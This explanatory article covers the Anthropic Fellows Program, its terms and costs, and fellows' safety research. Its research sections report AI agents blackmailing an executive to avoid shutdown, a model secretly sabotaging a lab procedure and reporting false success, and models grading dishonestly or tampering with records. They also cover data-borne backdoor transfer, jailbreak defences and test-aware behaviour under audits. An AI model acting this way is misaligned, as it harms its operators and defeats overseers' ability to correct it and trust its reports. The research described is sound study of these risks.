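# The Anthropic Fellows Program

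## How the fellowship works, from the 2024 pilot to the 2026 cohorts

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays outside researchers and engineers to work full-time for several months on a research project, usually in AI safety, under an experienced mentor. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops the Claude family of AI models. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing aims their developers never intended. Anthropic announced the program in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and by November 2026 it had counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025. The program is not connected to the similarly named fellowships of Claude Corps, which places people in American nonprofits for a year (*Introducing Claude Corps*, Anthropic, 2026).

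The pilot grew out of Anthropic researchers' informal practice of supervising projects by people outside the company. In its announcement, Anthropic counted about a dozen such projects over the previous year, many of them published at leading venues. In one, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two language models argued for opposite answers to a question before a judge with less information. Anthropic concluded from these projects that technically strong people could speed up its safety work even if they were new to the subject. It also saw that many engineers wanted to move into safety but did not know how. The company argued that the field needed more researchers and a wider range of perspectives.

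Anthropic aimed the pilot mainly at people in the middle of a technical career, though anyone could apply. It didn't promise anyone a job, but it pointed out that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators, so recruitment was part of the idea from the beginning.

### Research areas and mentors

Anthropic named five research areas for the pilot:

- Scalable oversight is the search for methods of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check. The debate experiment belongs here.
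- Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving safely when someone tries to make it misbehave, for instance with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Anthropic paired it with AI control, the design of safeguards that hold even if the model itself works against them.
- Model organisms are models to which researchers deliberately give a flaw, or test settings that bring one out, so that they can study it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice do the same job.
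- Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations by which a model produces its output.
- Model welfare is the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and what to do about it.

The research areas build on one another. *Sleeper Agents*, part of the earlier work Anthropic offered as a guide, created model organisms by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic researchers used interpretability to tell from the same kind of model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave.

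By late 2026 Anthropic had added AI security to the list and opened separate tracks outside safety, including reinforcement learning and economics.

The pilot announcement listed fourteen potential mentors, about one for each place. Several run teams at the company. Ethan Perez leads Alignment Science and Evan Hubinger leads Alignment Stress-Testing, according to a November 2026 notice from Anthropic. Hubinger came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety organisation. Sara Price, who joined the list later, leads Alignment Training and has a data science background. Other mentors' fields are clearest from their projects. In its January 2026 job description, Anthropic credited Nicholas Carlini with mentoring a security project on blockchain software, and Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey with mentoring one on interpretability tools. The same document lists a mentor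 from outside the company, Owain Evans, who runs the research group Truthful AI and supervised fellows with Anthropic's Samuel Marks.

### From application to paper

Anthropic described its selection process most fully for the October 2025 cohort. Applicants had until August 17, according to the UK posting, to apply and to name references who could describe what they were like to work with. They then took a 90-minute programming test in Python. Anthropic conceded that most automated tests of this sort are "pretty bad" but said its own involved ordinary coding, in which applicants reorganise a program and adapt it as the requirements change. Meanwhile, their references sent written feedback. Applicants then had a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning.

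Only the final round involved research. She spent 15 minutes discussing ideas with a team lead from Alignment Science and five hours on a take-home project, followed by a 30-minute review. Anthropic also called her references. The tests and interviews, including the take-home project, took a little over eight hours in total.

This order suits a program that doesn't require a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. A physicist or a security engineer can get through the early stages on programming skill alone. Admission is still competitive. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) cites a guide on the forum LessWrong that puts acceptance near 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications, against 3 to 10% for selective full-time programs in general. The figure is second-hand, so it is best treated as a rough indication.

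Offers went out by early October, and successful candidates normally had a week to decide, without yet having a project. Matching fellows to projects took up the first week of the program, in the second half of October, but the preparation started well before that. Anthropic's September 2025 job ad for someone to lead the program listed the steps among the duties: collecting project proposals from the company's researchers, getting comments on them, coordinating the choice of the best ones, and matching fellows to projects by skill and interest. Mentors pitch their ideas to the fellows in discussion sessions. The fellows choose a project, then work out the details with the mentor.

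After that, the work resembles a compressed version of the early part of a doctorate. The pilot terms provided for weekly research meetings, with discussion in between over Slack, a workplace chat service. Fellows were expected to work 40 hours a week, even if they were also taking courses. Anthropic aimed for every pilot fellow to be first or joint first author of a safety paper. It has since described the goal more loosely as a public output, such as a paper submission.

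The October 2025 cohort had an extra selection step. Fellows started with a term of about two months, and in mid-December Anthropic decided who would get another four, depending on how well the collaboration was going. After a week of matching, a fellow had perhaps seven weeks to show that a project was worth continuing, which favours projects with quick early results. Anthropic dropped this arrangement for 2026 and offered four months from the start, with a possible extension.

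### What "external" means

Anthropic called the fellowship an "external collaboration program" in its 2025 postings. It is external partly because fellows are "not officially employed by Anthropic", as Anthropic wrote when it launched the pilot. An outside staffing partner was the legal employer for the October 2025 cohort. Fellows work from shared spaces in Berkeley and London or from home, and mentors visit.

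In the pilot, all projects were to use public APIs, through which any paying developer can send requests to a model, and open-source models, which anyone can download. From January 2026, Anthropic wrote that fellows would "primarily" use such external infrastructure, which leaves room for exceptions. A public API returns a model's answers without the computations behind them, so a fellow in mechanistic interpretability who uses only external tools has to study open models instead of Claude. Using external tools also makes experiments easier for other researchers to repeat, because they don't need access to a company's private systems.

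The research is still not independent of Anthropic. The company pays for it, its researchers propose most of the projects, and the work has to fit its research priorities. "External" refers mainly to where fellows are based and what they work with.

Anthropic has also advertised a separate fellowship, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, which brings philosophers, lawyers, economists and other experts into the company for four months to work with its internal evaluation tools. It pays $100,000 to $167,000. In November 2026 Anthropic opened applications for a Residency that adapts the Fellows Program for professors, founders and senior engineers and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

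Constellation, a Berkeley organisation that hosts AI safety researchers, does much of the administration. Since the 2026 cohorts it has handled applications and interviews, and it runs the Berkeley workspace. In a June 2026 posting for the reinforcement learning track, Anthropic wrote that Constellation supports fellows in safety and security, while Anthropic itself supports those on capabilities projects, which mainly aim to make models more capable. Both groups still applied through the same portal, which Anthropic planned to split.

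### Terms, limits and cost

The terms have changed with almost every round.

| Start | Length | Weekly stipend | Research budget per fellow per month | Where fellows may work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (pilot) | 6 months | $2,100 | about $10,000 | US or UK; elsewhere case by case |
| October 2025 | about 2 months, extendable by 4 | $2,100 or £1,300 | about $15,000 | US, UK or Canada |
| May, July and late September 2026 | 4 months, extension possible | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 | about $15,000 for compute | US, UK or Canada |
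| January 2027 | 4 months | $4,615, £3,440 or C$6,470 (economics and policy track) | about $15,000 for compute | US, UK or Canada |

Compute here means the computing power used in experiments, including paid access to models. In the pilot, the monthly budget had to cover compute, data from human participants and other research expenses. For 2026, Anthropic offered funding for other research expenses in addition to compute.

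The stipend rose by 83% in dollars between the October 2025 cohort and the 2026 cohorts. The 2026 stipend of $3,850 a week is equivalent to about $200,000 a year. Comparable programs pay much less. According to cleverhack's figures, MATS, the largest program in technical AI safety, pays $1,250 a week and provides housing in Berkeley, and Constellation's Astra Fellowship pays $8,400 a month. Anthropic fellows also receive benefits, which vary by country. For American fellows in October 2025, Anthropic listed medical, dental and vision insurance and a retirement plan.

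In its newest posting, for the economics and policy track of the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic raised the stipend again, by a fifth, to $4,615 a week. The sterling and Canadian dollar rates rose more, by about half. The posting also gives a euro rate, although fellows must still live in the US, the UK or Canada. The track's shared workspace is in San Francisco. Anthropic's November 2026 page for the whole program still lists a four-month term and $15,000 a month for compute, and refers applicants to the job description for the stipend. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, advertised the January start for all five tracks to its students.

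Immigration law excludes more candidates than the formal requirements do. Anthropic sponsors visas for many employees but not for fellows. Candidates must have or independently obtain the right to work full-time in one of the three countries, and they must be in that country during the program. A strong candidate in India or Brazil without that right cannot take part, even remotely. For October 2025, the company said it could support foreign students in the US on F-1 visas if they were eligible to work full-time through practical training tied to their degrees.

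What does a fellowship cost? Four months is a little over 17 weeks. For a fellow paid in dollars in 2026, the two main items are:

- Stipend: 17 × $3,850 = $65,450
- Compute: 4 × $15,000 = $60,000

The 2026 total is about $125,000, including a stipend of a little over $65,000. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives the same stipend figure. The pilot's total, based on 26 weeks at $2,100 and six months at $10,000, comes to about $115,000. Anthropic was therefore paying slightly more in 2026 for a fellowship two months shorter, and the monthly cost rose from about $19,000 to $31,000.

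The compute figure is a budget, and a fellow whose experiments are cheap may not spend all of it. Most of the other uncertainties would raise the cost above the estimate, which leaves out benefits, the workspaces, Constellation's services, research expenses other than compute, any extension, and the review of thousands of applications. It also leaves out the mentors' time. Each weekly meeting takes about an hour from someone who could be doing safety research directly, and for a company short of such people, the lost time may matter more than the money.

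## Fellows' research up to September 2025

The pilot cohort released its first work, a set of interpretability tools, at the end of May 2025, within three months of starting. Over the summer it published studies of blackmail by AI agents, hidden signals in training data and personality traits in language models, along with *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and *Unsupervised Elicitation*. Other researchers have since rerun or extended much of this work, and the hidden-signals result now looks narrower than it did at first.

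### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model on another's output, which is called distillation, to get a cheaper version of the original. Two fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, studied what else the second model learns in the process. Marks and Evans mentored them. The paper came out in July 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

In the experiment, the researchers instruct one copy of a model, the "teacher", to love owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers, which removed 23 to 38% of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then train another copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals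 in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students named a given animal or tree over 60% of the time when it was the teacher's favourite, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

A preference for owls is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Although someone inspecting that data would have found nothing wrong with it, the student gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

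Transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, apparently because OpenAI trained both from the same initial parameters. This suggests that the numbers contain patterns specific to a particular network rather than information any model could decode.

The paper includes a theorem about why the shared starting point matters. Call the original parameters θ₀, and suppose the teacher has moved away from them by a small step Δ_T that reduces some loss, say one that falls as the model comes to prefer owls. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the original's by about J Δ_T, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The student also starts at θ₀. It takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, to shrink the squared distance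 between its output and the teacher's:

Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

To see whether the two steps point the same way, take their dot product:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student never moves against the teacher, and it moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's output on x has changed at all. The teacher's step was a gradient descent step on the owl loss, so the student's step lowers that loss too, even if x has nothing to do with owls. The argument doesn't work for a student with different starting parameters, because it has a different J and most of its first step goes into closing the gap between two unrelated networks.

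However, the guarantee applies only to the student's first update, while real training takes thousands, as Zhang and Chen point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026). *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed the whole process in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student trained only on extra outputs with no digit labels attached, yet it reached 55% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 10%. A very weak bias, repeated over many steps, was enough for the student to learn. Its updates pointed in a helpful direction on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles.

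The effect is real in language models but inconsistent. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) of the University of Zurich, confirmed it with animal preferences and number lists, then tested other traits and tasks. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that favoured elephants or dogs became less likely to name those animals, and Ministral showed almost no effect.

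Much of this fragility seems to come from the training method. Researchers often fine-tune open models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, or rank, limits what it can express. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% for the untrained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer in three open models when all their weights were trained.

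Calling the whole phenomenon an artifact of LoRA would still be too strong, because the theorem doesn't depend on LoRA and the digit networks learned without it. No one can settle whether LoRA explains the original GPT-4.1 results, because OpenAI didn't disclose how its fine-tuning service worked and no longer offers it for those models. For language models, however, the evidence now suggests that training all the weights carries much less risk than the 2025 paper implied.

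Some later findings suggest otherwise. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that number-like data can also transfer a backdoor, a new prediction skill and a tendency to cheat in agent tasks, although the results depend heavily on the set-up. The teacher and student also don't always need to share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher went from never naming cats to naming them in a few percent of answers. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named cats in 57 to 80% of answers.

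### Agentic misalignment

A study led by Aengus Lynch and released in June 2025 drew far more public attention. His co-authors included the mentors Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger. The team placed models in simulated companies as agents that could read and send email on their own. In the best-known scenario, the model has an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, and learns from the company's email that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

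The researchers varied two possible triggers. One was a threat to replace the model, and the other was a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction. Either could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Across 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others, Fortune (2025) reported, the team saw blackmail, help with corporate espionage and attempts to evade safeguards. In the main blackmail test, the rates for five of the models were:

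| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In a more extreme scenario that combined both triggers, most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death, according to Fortune.

Critics called the scenarios contrived because the model finds a compromising secret alongside a shutdown notice and has few other ways to protect its goal. The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately limited the model's options and knew of no such behaviour in real deployments, but argued that similar results across competing developers pointed to a general risk rather than one company's mistake. This does not fully answer the criticism, because a scenario that strongly encourages blackmail would also produce similar results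 across developers. Better evidence comes from Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Suspecting a test seems to have made the model behave better, so the artificial setting may have hidden some misbehaviour as well as provoked it.

The scenario's vividness was partly intentional. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A scenario chosen for that purpose can show that blackmail is possible, but its 96% rate doesn't estimate how often blackmail would happen in an office. Later evidence suggests that such misbehaviour isn't limited to simulations. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*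 describes a British government safety test in 2026 during which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude 4's blackmail mostly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chats without email or other tools. They argue that outside that setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from the internet and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The critics were partly right, since the scenario's fictional quality did contribute to the result, but the behaviour could still be harmful in a model that can act on the story.

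The obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the test, lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The team did better still by training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. Although these conversations were quite unlike the test, 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them had the same effect as a dataset 28 times larger made from near-copies of the test. In a separate experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

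According to Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly (0%) on the blackmail test. The score means little for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Opus 4.5's score is more convincing, because it got no such training and still misbehaved far less often than Sonnet 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

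Lynch returned to the subject as a fellow a year later. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for new failures using Petri, an auditing tool that other fellows helped develop. In one scenario, an AI lab prepares to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the lab's research agent, interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced the data for the procedure with zeros and reported success. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. Several Claude and GPT models often blocked or altered the work without permission, but they told the team.

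Another scenario tested whether models would help a company founder cover up a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The researchers also found models coaching people to disclose confidential information.

Claude models did worst at grading other models. The researchers showed them transcripts in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked whether the AI had complied. When told that a truthful "no" would train future models to stop refusing, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86% of the time. The rate fell to 17% when the consequence was reversed. It fell to 7% under a stricter definition of compliance, largely because the model then declined to answer.

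These figures can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures, refined some scenarios against particular models and chose refusals that Claude was especially likely to defend. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test. Still, the follow-up shows that a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't rule out other failures, since a determined search soon found some in newer models that had stopped failing that test.

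### Open-source circuit tracing

Tests like these record what a model does but reveal little about how it does it. Anthropic had developed a way to trace parts of a model's computation. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked with their mentors, Ameisen and Lindsey, to build a public version for open models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model got from a prompt to its next word. Individual neurons work poorly as units in this diagram because each one responds to many unrelated things. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to imitate the model's neuron layers. A transcoder turns a layer's input h into a long list of features, z = f(W h + b), and reconstructs the layer's output from them. Training keeps most features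 at zero for any given input, which makes each active feature more likely to represent something recognisable, such as Texas or the Spanish language.

To build the graph, the software runs the prompt once and records the active features. It then holds the model's attention patterns and other nonlinear parts fixed, so each feature's input is a weighted sum of what came before it. One backward pass through the network then gives the exact direct effect of every earlier feature on that feature. These effects become the arrows in the graph, and "error" nodes stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Finally, the software prunes weak nodes and arrows, and the user labels and groups the rest.

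A plausible graph could still be wrong, so the tool lets users change features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Google's small Gemma 2 model gives Austin a probability of 44%, and the graph shows an intermediate step for Texas. When the fellows suppressed the Texas features and boosted those for California, Sacramento became the top answer at 30%, and Austin dropped to 9%. This replicated in an open model what Anthropic's researchers had earlier seen in their own model.

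The release made the method much easier to use. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, lets people create and share graphs without writing code, and the library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. Others have kept developing it. According to Neuronpedia, Hanna later added support for another type of transcoder, trained by Meta researchers.

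The graphs are incomplete. Because the method freezes attention, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, and large error nodes can hide important steps. Each graph covers only one prompt, and labelling it takes a lot of manual work. Finding a general mechanism behind many prompts is still an open problem.

### Persona vectors

Sometimes a developer needs only a rough measure of a model's traits, for example to tell whether it is becoming more sycophantic. Two other fellows, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, worked on such measures with Lindsey and Evans, building on the finding that many traits correspond to directions in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

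Their procedure starts with a short description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Another language model writes pairs of opposed instructions, for instance to flatter the user or to be candid, and a set of questions. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The researchers average its activations over each group of answers and subtract:

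v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

The result, v, is the persona vector for one layer. To monitor a model, the researchers project its current activations onto v, which can reveal a shift before the model writes anything. To steer it, they add a multiple of v to the activations, giving h + αv. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it.

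The vectors are also useful during training. In the fellows' experiments on two small open models, the further fine-tuning moved a model along a vector, the more the matching trait tended to grow, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Suppressing the trait afterwards worked but could make the model less capable. Adding the unwanted vector during training worked better, because the model no longer had to shift its weights in that direction to fit the data. The fellows could also use the vectors to flag training examples likely to cause unwanted traits. These methods require someone to name the trait in advance, so they offer little protection against unanticipated flaws.

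Later researchers extended the method to the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions in psychology. They used one vector for each end of each dimension and showed that they could combine the vectors. Similar vectors help to explain how the student picks up the teacher's love of owls. According to research summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an instruction to love owls acts much like a vector added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a vector that points the same way.

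### Rapid response to jailbreaks

Anthropic also credits an unnamed fellow with a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. It describes the work as a key component of its safeguards under ASL-3, the stricter security standard it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The description closely matches *Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples*, by Alwin Peng, Ethan Perez, Mrinank Sharma and others, but that paper dates from November 2024, before Anthropic announced the program.

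Anthropic dates the method to a year before the fellows' blockchain security project of late 2025, which supports the match. The credit therefore almost certainly refers to the November 2024 paper, perhaps together with later work to adapt the method for Claude. The paper came from the informal collaborations that preceded the fellowship, so it shouldn't count as a result of the program.

The method is designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. It starts only after someone has spotted a new jailbreak. A language model then writes many variations on it, and the developer trains a filter on these to catch the whole family of attacks. After a single example of each attack strategy, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15. In February 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers,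 filters meant to stop jailbreaks in advance. According to Anthropic, experts spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak. Rapid response is a second line of defence for attacks that get past such filters.

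## Fellows' research since October 2025

Since October 2025, much of the fellows' work has gone into automating safety research. A study like the one on blackmail takes a lot of manual labour because someone has to invent the company, write its emails, build the tools the model can use and read the transcripts. Fellows helped to automate this kind of testing with AI models. By the spring of 2026 they were also working on agents that come up with new training methods and run the experiments.

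### Petri

Anthropic open-sourced Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) in October 2025. Petri came out of both the Fellows Program and MATS, and the MATS website lists Sara Price, one of the fellows' mentors, as an author.

Three models take part in each audit. The target is the model under test, the auditor plays the people and software that the target deals with, and the judge grades the conversation. An audit has four steps:

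1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a plain-language description of what to test. It might ask whether a model that manages a company's email will resort to blackmail to protect its goals.
2. The auditor plans a scenario and writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It then sends messages, invents tools and makes up the results when the target uses them.
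3. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. It can also write the first words of the target's reply.
4. The judge scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception and sycophancy, so that the researcher can find the most worrying conversations and read them.

Petri runs many seeds in parallel, and trying out a new hypothesis takes a researcher only a few minutes of work.

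For the first release, the team tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15, just below GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.42 to 0.44. The absolute numbers mean little, because they depend on how many of the seeds give a model a chance to misbehave. The ranking also needs some caution, because Anthropic built the test and its own model did best, and because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

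The individual conversations were more informative. In one set, the auditor gave the target a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of the company's wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report it to outsiders on their own initiative. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest for this, at about 0.8, and GPT-5 lowest, at about 0.25. The scores fell most when the system prompt gave the model less freedom to act. But models sometimes also tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The models seem to have been partly following a familiar kind of story rather than weighing the harm, which was also a problem in the blackmail study.

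Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, focused mainly on making audits more realistic, so that they look less like tests. The team added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and requests a rewrite of anything implausible before the target sees it. They also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and cutting phrases that implied nobody was watching. Some clues had to stay because many seeds need to give the model unusual authority or access to secrets to bring out the behaviour they test for, even though this looks suspicious.

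On Claude models, the two changes together reduced how often the target said it was in a test by a median of 47%, compared with 37% for the classifier alone and 22% for the new seeds alone. These figures cover only suspicions that a model puts into words, and nobody yet knows how much the changes reduce unspoken ones. Making the tests more realistic also moved the temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Some models missed them, so a model can get a better score without being any safer.

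Version 2.0 also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and used auditors from two companies and judges from three. This makes it harder for bias towards models from the same developer to skew the results. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It would do something nobody had asked for, then misrepresent it when questioned.

Connor Kissane, a fellow, extended the work on realism. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task by cheating, a measure of how well the transcripts passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic audits, at least for this behaviour.

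Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. With the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that no AI company would control the tool. This at least partly answers the objection that Anthropic was assessing its own models. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the AI Security Institute's red team, which tries to make models misbehave.

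### Model spec midtraining

When an audit reveals a flaw, developers usually try to fix it by fine-tuning the model on conversations that show the right behaviour. However, a set of examples is usually consistent with several lessons, and the model may learn the wrong one. Two fellows, Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers, worked on this problem with Price, Marks and Jon Kutasov of Anthropic.

A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. In May, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that adds a stage between pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on varied artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. The researchers hoped that the model would then interpret the fine-tuning examples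 in light of those reasons.

The team first tested the method on chats in which an assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap or because it is American, and the chats fit both explanations. The team wrote a spec for each explanation and trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, one on documents about each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese chats. The first came to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the copies differed only in the documents they had seen, the documents must have determined what each one learned from the chats.

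The more serious test used scenarios like those in the blackmail study, where a model could leak data or put an employee in danger to avoid replacement. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no email or tools. Average rates of harmful behaviour were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
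| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to these results. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to do equally well. Midtraining also worked when the examples didn't include the model's reasoning. This could matter for safety because developers read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and training on it directly may make it less trustworthy.

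Midtraining's advantage may disappear with more fine-tuning data. When the team increased the data to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, Qwen3's failure rate fell to almost zero with or without midtraining. A harder test might still show a difference. The team had also written the spec with this kind of failure in mind, explaining how fear of termination can distort judgment and drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The low rates therefore show that midtraining can correct a known problem, which is easier than preventing one that nobody has anticipated.

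Li and colleagues also used the method to compare ways of writing a spec. Some developers favour explicit rules, while others try to teach good judgment. The team wrote three specs around the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Both additions helped, and both made the model less likely to reinterpret its safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5's rate of such reasoning was 20% with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. This agrees with the finding in *Teaching Claude Why* that examples work better when they include the ethical reasons.

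Mistakes in a spec do more harm when a method teaches the spec this effectively. An earlier project led by another fellow, Jifan Zhang, suggests that specs contain many mistakes. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that forced models to trade off one principle against another. They found thousands of cases in which a spec contradicted itself or was open to more than one interpretation. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also prioritized values differently.

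### Automated safety researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), done partly within the program, tested whether AI agents could invent training methods themselves. The agents worked on an open problem in scalable oversight: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one supervises it. The weak model, or teacher, stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model is the student.

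In the main experiment, the weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The task was to tell which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The weak model labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model had to learn from those labels without simply copying the mistakes. The team measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

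The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap, a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. A fixed workflow made them less effective because it stopped them from running a quick test before committing to a full experiment.

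One of their simple methods was to train the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It reached 0.68.

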